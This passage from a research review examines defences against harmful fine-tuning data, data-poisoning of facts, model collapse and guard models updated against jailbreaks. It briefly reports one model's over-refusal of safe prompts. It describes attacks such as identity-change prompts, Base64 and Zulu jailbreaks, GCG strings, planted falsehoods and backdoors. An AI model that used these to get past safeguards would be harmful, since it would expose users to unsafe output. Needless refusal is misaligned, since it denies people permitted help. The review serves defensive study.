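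|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 93.8% |
| 10% | 33.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 93.7% |
| 20% | 61.7 | 25.5 | 1.3 | 93.7% |
| 50% | not reported | 77.2 | 1.2 | 93.0% |
| 90% | not reported | 75.9 | 1.5 | 92.9% |

These very good results come mainly from training on safe examples, which is a form of replay, and less from the weights. With 30 per cent harmful data, the harmful score was 78.1 when Hu and colleagues kept the weights but removed the safe examples. It was 11.2 with safe examples and no weights, and adding the weights reduced it to 1.2.

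When all the customer's data were harmful, the weights could not have helped much, because they always add up to one. BDS still had a harmful score of 1.8, but Hu and colleagues used 5,000 safe examples here instead of 1,000.

They also tested BDS against unfamiliar attacks. The safe set came from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts and answers, so they took the harmful fine-tuning samples from two other collections, RealToxicityPrompts and AdvBench. With 10 or 30 per cent harmful data, BDS's harmful score stayed between 0.8 and 1.9, while Booster's was between 18.2 and 28.4. In another attack, they began each sample with a prompt telling the model to take on a new, obedient identity. BDS scored at most 1.7, even when 80 per cent of the data were harmful.

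The standard harmful score uses BeaverTails prompts, which resemble the safe set even when the attack data do not. On XSTest, a separate set of safe and unsafe prompts, the BDS model complied with 11 per cent of the unsafe prompts, though some of those answers were harmless, such as one that rejected a racist premise. The model also refused 21 per cent of the safe prompts, including a question about a video game. Hu and colleagues attribute these refusals to the original model but don't report its XSTest score.

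### Scoring samples by internal states

Other selectors compare a sample's internal representation with those of known safe and unsafe responses. They need no gradients and no trained ranker.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LARF, which first finds the layer of the model that most affects refusals. LARF scales each layer's parameters up and down by 10 or 20 per cent and counts how many borderline prompts the model refuses. In Llama3-8B, layer 13 had the largest effect.

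LARF then takes a set of harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and averages the layer's state over each kind of response. If r is the state for a training sample, the score is

risk = cosine(r, average unsafe) − cosine(r, average safe).

To check the ranking, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on the 1,000 Alpaca samples with the highest risk. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 3.5 to 39 per cent. It rose to 18.5 per cent with random samples and fell to zero with the 1,000 lowest-risk samples.

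Filtering a realistic dataset helped much less. Across eight combinations of model and subject (programming, medicine or maths), the attack success rate after LARF filtering averaged about three percentage points below the random baseline. The reduction ranged from zero to six points, and task accuracy hardly changed. Even if a selector finds the worst 1,000 samples, removing them may therefore give little protection, because the remaining samples can also do damage.

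In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced a method called DataShield that measures movement towards compliance. Using 100 harmful prompts, they subtract the average state for refusals from the average state for compliant answers. This gives a direction v. Each training sample then gets the score

risk = (state for the training response − state for the model's own response) · v.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the state for the training response is (3, 4) and the state for the model's own response is (3, 1). Their projections onto v are 5.0 and 2.6, so the risk is the difference, 2.4. Generating a response to every prompt would take too long, so the software uses the state at the end of the prompt in place of the state for the model's own response.

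A separate method from July 2026 is also called DataShield. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, argue that one direction in one model is too narrow a description of safety. In each of three models, they find 16 main directions for safe responses and 16 for unsafe ones. If 70 per cent of a sample's squared length lies in the unsafe directions and 40 per cent in the safe ones, its risk for that model is the difference, 0.3. The final score is the average over the three models, so a developer can filter a dataset once and use it to fine-tune a model other than those three.

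### Comparing the methods

Zhang and colleagues compared the June DataShield with competing methods by removing the riskiest 20 per cent of 10,000 samples and fine-tuning on the rest. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4, whose requests are known to be hard for fine-tuned models to refuse.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | SEAL | LARF | June DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
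| Llama3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 16.3% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama3, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 53.8% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 43.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 55.3% | 52.3% | 51.3% |

Every filter helped, but models trained on filtered Dolly data still answered about half or more of the harmful requests. The comparison doesn't include a random baseline or report task accuracy. Some of the figures also look like copying errors. On all three safety tests, the results for Qwen2.5 trained on unfiltered Dolly data are identical to those for a different method on Llama3.

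The July study, by Wu and colleagues, is more complete. They removed 20 per cent of Alpaca or Dolly and fine-tuned four models on the rest, none of which they had used to build their selector. These averages, calculated from their results, cover both datasets and two sets of harmful requests. SOT, another 2026 method, learns sample weights from safe and harmful examples. The win rate measures general helpfulness.

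| Data used | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 48.0% | 68.1% |
| 20% removed at random | 42.4% | 66.5% |
| SEAL | 29.7% | 65.7% |
| LARF | 24.9% | 66.2% |
| SOT | 23.7% | 66.0% |
| July DataShield | 15.1% | 67.7% |

Removing samples at random had a small effect, so most of the protection came from choosing the right ones. When competing methods could score the data with the model being fine-tuned, the July DataShield kept a clear lead over SOT on three of the four models but lost almost all of it on Phi-3. Its win rate fell by 0.4 or 0.5 points in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which is surprisingly regular for separate training runs.

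In all three papers, the new method did best overall. LARF's ranking above SEAL is more credible, because both DataShield teams found it and neither had a stake in it.

Reddy and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company DatologyAI, tested gradients on a much larger dataset, Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples. Their method compresses each example's gradient, as LESS does, and uses only the last four blocks of a 600-million-parameter model. It scored the whole dataset in about an hour on eight processors. They then removed the 20 per cent of examples whose gradients best matched those of about 43,000 unsafe responses.

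They compared this with random removal, an LLM judge that graded each example's safety, and the earlier gradient method of He, Xia and Henderson, but not with SEAL, LARF or either DataShield. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three training runs, for GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each harmful request.

| Model | Full data | Random removal | LLM judge | He and colleagues | New gradient filter |
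|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Compared with random removal, the filter also lowered by about three to six points the success rate of an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns. On the largest model, no ability score fell by more than about a point. The 22 per cent reduction that Reddy and colleagues emphasise is relative, from 47.7 to 37.0 per cent on the Qwen model. The gradient filter is therefore better than grading the text, but the fine-tuned models remain easy to attack.

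The filter's choices are hard to interpret. It removed about 40 per cent of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two sources meant to teach safe behaviour. One of the removed examples was a short refusal of a request about illegal pornography. The filter may have scored it highly because its prompt resembled prompts in the unsafe set, which contained no refusals.

The studies' findings also differ on what risky data look like. Zhang and colleagues found that high-risk Dolly samples had longer responses and more often involved brainstorming or open questions. Reddy and colleagues found no consistent effect of length, and their filter tended to remove simple coding tasks and maths word problems. A developer therefore can't replace these selectors with a simple rule about format or length.

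### Masking or rewriting a sample

Removing a whole sample also removes whatever it teaches about the task. Wu and colleagues offer a version of their method that masks only the risky segments of a response, keeping them in the text but excluding them from the loss. The model's internal states carry information forward, so harmless words after a dangerous one would also look risky. The method therefore scores each segment by its largest increase in risk from one token to the next. Masking gave an average attack success rate of 14.9 per cent, about the same as removing whole samples, and a win rate of 67.2 per cent, which was slightly lower.

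Another option is to have an LLM rewrite the response and train on the new version. This makes sense when a useful answer contains one bad passage, since the model still gets a complete example to learn from. It is less promising for harmless-looking samples, which have no obvious passage to change. The rewriting model also has to detect the problem, and most of the fluent biased claims in Graf and colleagues' test remained after rewriting.

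### Choosing the safe examples

A developer can also select among the safe examples. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) does this before the customer's data arrive. Its selector gives more weight to safe examples that leave the model with a low loss on other safe examples even after a simulated step of harmful training.

Pharmacist selected 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails examples for safety training. After training on these and then fine-tuning on data with up to 30 per cent harmful samples, Llama2-7B had an average harmful score of 61.6, compared with 65.1 for 5,000 random examples and 62.1 for the full set. Safety training took 1.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the full set, but making the selection took 3.9 hours. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can reuse the selection for other models.

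Changing the source of the safe examples made a far larger difference than selecting among them. With all 5,018 examples from another collection, RepNoise-Refusal, the average harmful score was 25.9, 36 points lower than with all of BeaverTails. Within either collection, selecting examples improved on random choice by less than four points. A developer should probably compare several safe datasets before working on a selector for one of them.

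### Removing a dangerous subject before pretraining

Refusals are easy to undo partly because the model still has the underlying knowledge. A developer can instead keep that knowledge out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons.

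The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, such as text supplied by a search tool.

Filtering a subject out of the training data suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model can't easily explain a laboratory technique it never learned, but it needs no rare knowledge to write a threatening letter or a convincing scam. Benign fine-tuning can still make a filtered model more compliant, and the filtering only limits what that model can reveal about the subject.

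### Harms missing from the safe set

Each of the fine-tuning selectors depends on trusted examples of safe behaviour, unsafe behaviour or both. Most of these examples pair an openly harmful request with a refusal or a compliant answer, so the selectors may not detect harms that involve no refusal.

A company might fine-tune a tax assistant on 1,000 answers, 50 of which confidently tell people to deduct private holidays as business expenses. The safe set contains refusals to help with bombs, drugs and fraud. The 50 answers don't conflict with those refusals, so the model can learn them easily while staying safe by the safe set's standard. Their loss soon falls, and if it falls below the average, BDS gives them more weight. LARF and the June DataShield would probably treat them much like the other tax answers, because their tone is equally helpful. These selectors could also miss backdoors,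 as general-purpose ones can.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe behaviour in law, medicine and finance may differ from what general tests capture. Reddy and colleagues also tested only general safety, using a single set of unsafe responses. The unfamiliar attacks on BDS changed the source of the harmful samples, but those samples were still recognisably toxic or dangerous. A stronger test would exclude one category of harm, such as bad medical advice, from the trusted examples, add samples of it to the training data, and measure that category separately.

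Gradients can sometimes connect harms that look unrelated. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on other subjects. Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples by comparing their gradients with those of such answers. When one sample of each kind was compared, the insecure one scored higher 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model, where chance would be 50 per cent. But the method needed examples of the harmful answers, which the researchers collected from models that already gave them.

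## Does continual updating make a model more or less exposed to bad data?

Continual updating can do either. A developer who updates a model regularly can counter a new attack by training the model on a few dozen examples, but every update is another chance for false or hostile text to enter the training data. The best evidence for the benefit comes from a small classifier that screens an LLM's prompts, while some of the evidence for the risk comes from LLMs themselves.

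### Answering a new attack with new data

Many companies run a guard model that reads each prompt before their LLM does and blocks the unsafe ones. A guard trained only once goes out of date because people keep inventing jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that safeguards miss it. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard, on 100 unsafe prompts. It caught 72 per cent in plain English but only 12 per cent when the same prompts were in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

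Their own guard, AdaptiveGuard, is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, trained on about 19,000 short prompts labelled safe or unsafe. To notice unfamiliar prompts, the software takes the model's average internal state f(x) for a prompt x and measures how far it lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one:

distance = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)].

Here μ is the class average, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction. The formula gives what is called the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the training prompts typically vary by 1 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A prompt that lies 0.5 from the average in the first direction has a distance of 0.5, but one that lies 0.5 away in the second has a distance of 5. The software takes the smaller of the two class distances. If it exceeds the distance of 99 per cent of the training prompts,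 the software treats the prompt as unfamiliar and triggers an update.

This method flagged 95.5 per cent of 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types. However, Yang and colleagues had used some 17,000 other jailbreaks to train the guard to separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones, so jailbreaks were not entirely new to it.

They then updated the guard on about 50 flagged prompts of each type, one at a time, and tested it on 50 more. In the main experiment, they restored the original guard before each new type of attack. It reached its best defence after a median of two updates, though the hardest attack took 38. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts stayed at about 85 per cent, never moving by more than 0.4 points. These updates used LoRA. Updating all the parameters instead lowered the F1 score to 80 per cent.

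In a second experiment, closer to real use, a single guard learned all ten attacks in turn. After training on each attack, it caught every test prompt of that type. Yang and colleagues conclude that it also kept its defences against earlier attacks, but they tested it only on the attack it had just learned. Their tests would not have shown whether the tenth round of updates weakened the defence against the first attack. The attack tests also contained no harmless prompts in unusual formats, so a guard that blocked everything in Zulu would have scored 100 per cent on the attack that translates harmful requests into Zulu.

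False alarms could be a bigger problem in deployment. The published figures imply that the method also flagged about 3.5 per cent of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, 100,000 prompts would produce about 96 correct flags and 3,500 false ones. All the updates in these experiments used real attacks, so the results don't show what happens when a guard also trains on its false alarms. Without a person or a second system to label the flagged prompts, the guard might gradually learn to block unusual but harmless requests. An attacker could speed this up by sending many such requests.

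AdaptiveGuard updated a guard and left the LLM behind it unchanged, so its results are evidence only about guards. A guard makes one yes-or-no decision, and a bad update to it can't damage the LLM's knowledge.

### False statements in an update

Suppose each monthly update has a 2 per cent chance of letting in a successful attack. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent, after a year and about 52 per cent after three. This invented example assumes that attacks never fade, although Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened one of their backdoors. But an attacker who can examine each new version may improve with practice.

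Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether continued pretraining could overwrite facts a model had already learned. They chose 52 well-known facts and gave each a plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. For each fact, they generated passages in the style of social media, encyclopaedias, news, forums and academic papers. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on different mixtures of true and false passages.

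| False share of passages | Answers that matched the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55% |

These figures come from the revised paper of February 2026. The first version gave much higher figures, including 21 to 28 per cent for the lowest dose. Larger models were not consistently safer in either version.

The shares are easy to misread because the training text was only about these 52 facts. The length of the runs implies roughly 900 passages per fact, so at the lowest dose the model saw about 90 false passages and about 800 true ones for each fact. An attacker could hardly write a tenth of everything online about the capital of France, but could easily do so for a small company or a new drug. Churina and colleagues report that specialised facts were harder to change than everyday ones, which might limit this danger. But even their specialised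 facts, such as the name for a doctor who operates on people, are common knowledge.

They also measured which answer the models favoured at each layer by comparing the scores (logits) for the first token of the true and false answers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, most of the change occurred in roughly the last ten of its 36 layers. The final layer strongly favoured the false answers after a tenth of the training when every passage was false, but had barely begun to favour them halfway through when half the passages were false.

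The earlier layers changed less, so some of the original knowledge may survive. Copying internal states from a clean model into a poisoned one restored the correct answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. This technique is useful for studying the damage but not for repairing it, since a developer who still has the clean model can use that instead.

Whether clean data can reverse the damage is still unknown. The workshop abstract for *Layer of Truth* lists reversibility as something to measure but gives no result, and the first version of the paper leaves reversal to future work.

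Long training on a narrow set of text, with no replay of older data, probably caused most of the drop in common-sense reasoning that Churina and colleagues also blame on the false statements. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, their poisoned 3-billion-parameter models lost 12 to 16 points on average. A control model trained on clean passages had lost 15 to 17 points by late in its training.

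### Training on earlier models' output

Fresh web text can also be a problem when nobody has planted anything in it. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74 per cent of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered. A developer who refreshes a corpus from the web is therefore training partly on the output of earlier models. Over several generations, this can cause a cumulative loss of quality or variety, known as model collapse.

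*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times and never gets a 2, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If they then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it can never show a 2 again. Much the same can happen with language models:

1. A model trains on a limited sample of human text, in which some rare material is missing by chance.
2. The model reproduces even that sample imperfectly, because it has limited capacity or because training doesn't find the best parameters.
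3. The model writes new text, which is another limited sample and may leave out more of the rare material.
4. The next model trains on this text, and nothing in it shows what has gone missing.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the new text replaces the old data or adds to it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size for the next generation. Loss on the original kind of story rose across generations when the new dataset replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to that data.

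Adding data also makes the training set larger, so a control experiment replaced the old data with an equally large amount of new machine-written text. Loss still rose, but more slowly. Simple linear models show why. Suppose each generation's batch of data introduces a random error of the same typical size. If the batch replaces all the earlier data, the next model inherits the whole error. If the batch is added to the earlier data in generation i, it makes up only 1/i of the total, so its error shifts the next model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The table shows the total squared error relative to the first model's.

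| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever larger batches | Add to old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The last column never exceeds about 1.64, while the other two grow without limit. In this simplified model, keeping the original data therefore prevents unlimited growth, which extra machine-written text can't do.

The latest theory deals with a more realistic case, in which some new human data arrive each time but nobody can tell which they are. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a model that estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from all the data collected so far. They proved that the estimates converge on the true values exactly when

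Σ (1 − αₜ) × (size of batch t / size of the pool after adding it) = ∞,

where αₜ is the machine-made share of batch t. Each term is the share of the pool that consists of newly arrived real data. Any fixed real share above zero is enough, and the share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly.

Convergence may still take a very long time. If less than half of each batch is machine-made, the squared error in the mean falls as fast as it would with purely real data, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves it. If more than half is machine-made and batch size is constant, the paper's equations imply that the error falls roughly as t^(−2(1−α)) after t rounds, where α is the machine-made share. Halving the error then takes four times as many rounds if 75 per cent of each batch is machine-made, and 32 times as many if 90 per cent is.

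By contrast, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause model collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible.

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. One definition covers any model that is worse than a model trained on real data alone, while another covers only models whose error grows without limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on real data, which is collapse under the first definition but not necessarily the second.

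Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 experiments, think the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers throwing away all their old data. But they take the loss of rare material seriously. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that minority languages and dialects are especially exposed because models already assign them low probability and there is little real text to offset generated text.

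Adding new data to the old doesn't fully prevent this loss. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of faces, the models trained on accumulated data still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. Part of the reason is dilution. If 10 of 10,000 original documents are in a dialect and five more batches of 10,000 contain none, the dialect's share falls from 0.1 to 0.017 per cent. Turgeman and Tirer's theorem offers little reassurance here because it covers a single bell curve, which has no rare subgroups such as dialects.

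### When the selector prefers likely text

A selector could speed up these losses. Language models tend to write text that similar models assign high probability to, so a selector that selects for low-loss text will probably favour machine-written pages. If half of a pool is machine-written and the selector keeps those pages three times as often as human ones, the selected data will be 75 per cent machine-written. Under Turgeman and Tirer's theory, halving the error would then take about four times as many rounds, compared with about twice as many for the unselected pool.

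Rare kinds of human text also become rarer. If a dialect makes up 1 per cent of the pool and the selector keeps it half as often as other text, its share falls to about 0.5 per cent after one round and about 0.03 per cent after five, assuming that the model trained on each selection writes the next pool. The real decline could be steeper, because a model trained on less of the dialect predicts it less well, and the selector then gives it even lower scores.

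Keeping the old data in storage doesn't solve this problem. The reassuring results about accumulation apply to models that each train on everything collected so far. If a selector rescores the whole pool before every update and keeps rejecting the old dialect pages, the developer is in effect replacing the data for that dialect rather than adding to them.

This argument rests on reasoning, not an experimental result, though Wang, Salzmann and colleagues saw a similar narrowing within a single fine-tuning run when they weighted tokens by the current model's probabilities. The closest experiment on selection and collapse, in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), used images and shows that a different selector can help. The pool held 32,768 original photographs, 10,000 generated images and 10,000 new photographs. A model trained on 40,000 images chosen from it by an entropy-based method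 did far better than one trained on 40,000 chosen at random.

However, preferring unlikely text would be a poor remedy for LLMs, because selectors that favor high-loss text also tend to pick junk and planted falsehoods. It is safer to set a minimum share for old human text and for each rare source before scoring begins.

### Safeguards for repeated updates

The most direct safeguard is a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that collects the mistakes a small model makes in use, builds training data from them and retrains the model. The system rejects any new version that fails more than two of the test questions the model previously got right. On the company's benchmark of simulated usage logs with increasing amounts of noise, simple retraining lowered performance by up to 43 points,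 while Pioneer Agent maintained or improved performance in all seven scenarios. Pioneer Agent also chose its data more carefully and used replay, so the difference can't be attributed to the tests alone.

Such a check can miss small losses. With 100 test questions, an update that breaks 2 per cent of old answers would pass about two-thirds of the time. If each version has to match only the one before it, twelve such updates could break more than a fifth of the original answers. Developers should also compare new versions with a fixed early one, as the Thomson Reuters team did.

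The tests also need to cover facts that somebody might want to change. TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, detected almost none of the damage in the *Layer of Truth* experiments. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 24.2 per cent before the updates and between 23.6 and 25.5 per cent on average after them, even at doses of bad data where most of its answers to the targeted questions had become false. A developer of a medical model could keep a private list of drug doses and interactions and test the model on it after every update.

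Keeping a trusted core of old data has better experimental support. Replay reduced forgetting in most of the experiments that tried it, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that keeping the original data limits the damage from machine-written text. Atreja and colleagues take 10 to 20 per cent of each update from the model's earlier training data. Text archived before late 2022 is especially valuable as a core because LLMs wrote very little of it. But this text can't correct false claims about later events, and its outdated facts need replacing from time to time.

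Records of where data came from make it possible to remove a bad source later. Pioneer Agent logs each dataset version, along with its composition, quality decisions and test results, but nobody has tested how much this log helps. Theory suggests that knowing which text is machine-written would help most when such text makes up more than half of each batch, but Turgeman and Tirer describe reliable detection as an open problem. A developer can at least label the synthetic text it produces itself. It shouldn't reject that text automatically, since synthetic data can be a practical substitute where real data are scarce (*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, 2026).

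Finally, developers need to be able to return to an earlier version. *Towards Automatic Continual Learning* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for updating a medical model that supports such rollbacks. A small proxy model scores incoming examples, the main model trains on the selected ones, and the new version replaces the old one only if it does better in an automatic evaluation. Training on a third of the data this way gave better results than training on all of it. Lin and colleagues don't report a separate test of the rollbacks.

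In this system, the proxy model trains on the same new data as the LLM, so a bad batch can distort both the LLM and the scores used to select later data. To undo the damage, the developer would have to restore earlier versions of both models and remove the bad batch from the pool, or the next update could cause the same problem again. A rollback also discards everything useful the LLM has learned since the saved version, so less is lost if somebody notices the damage early.
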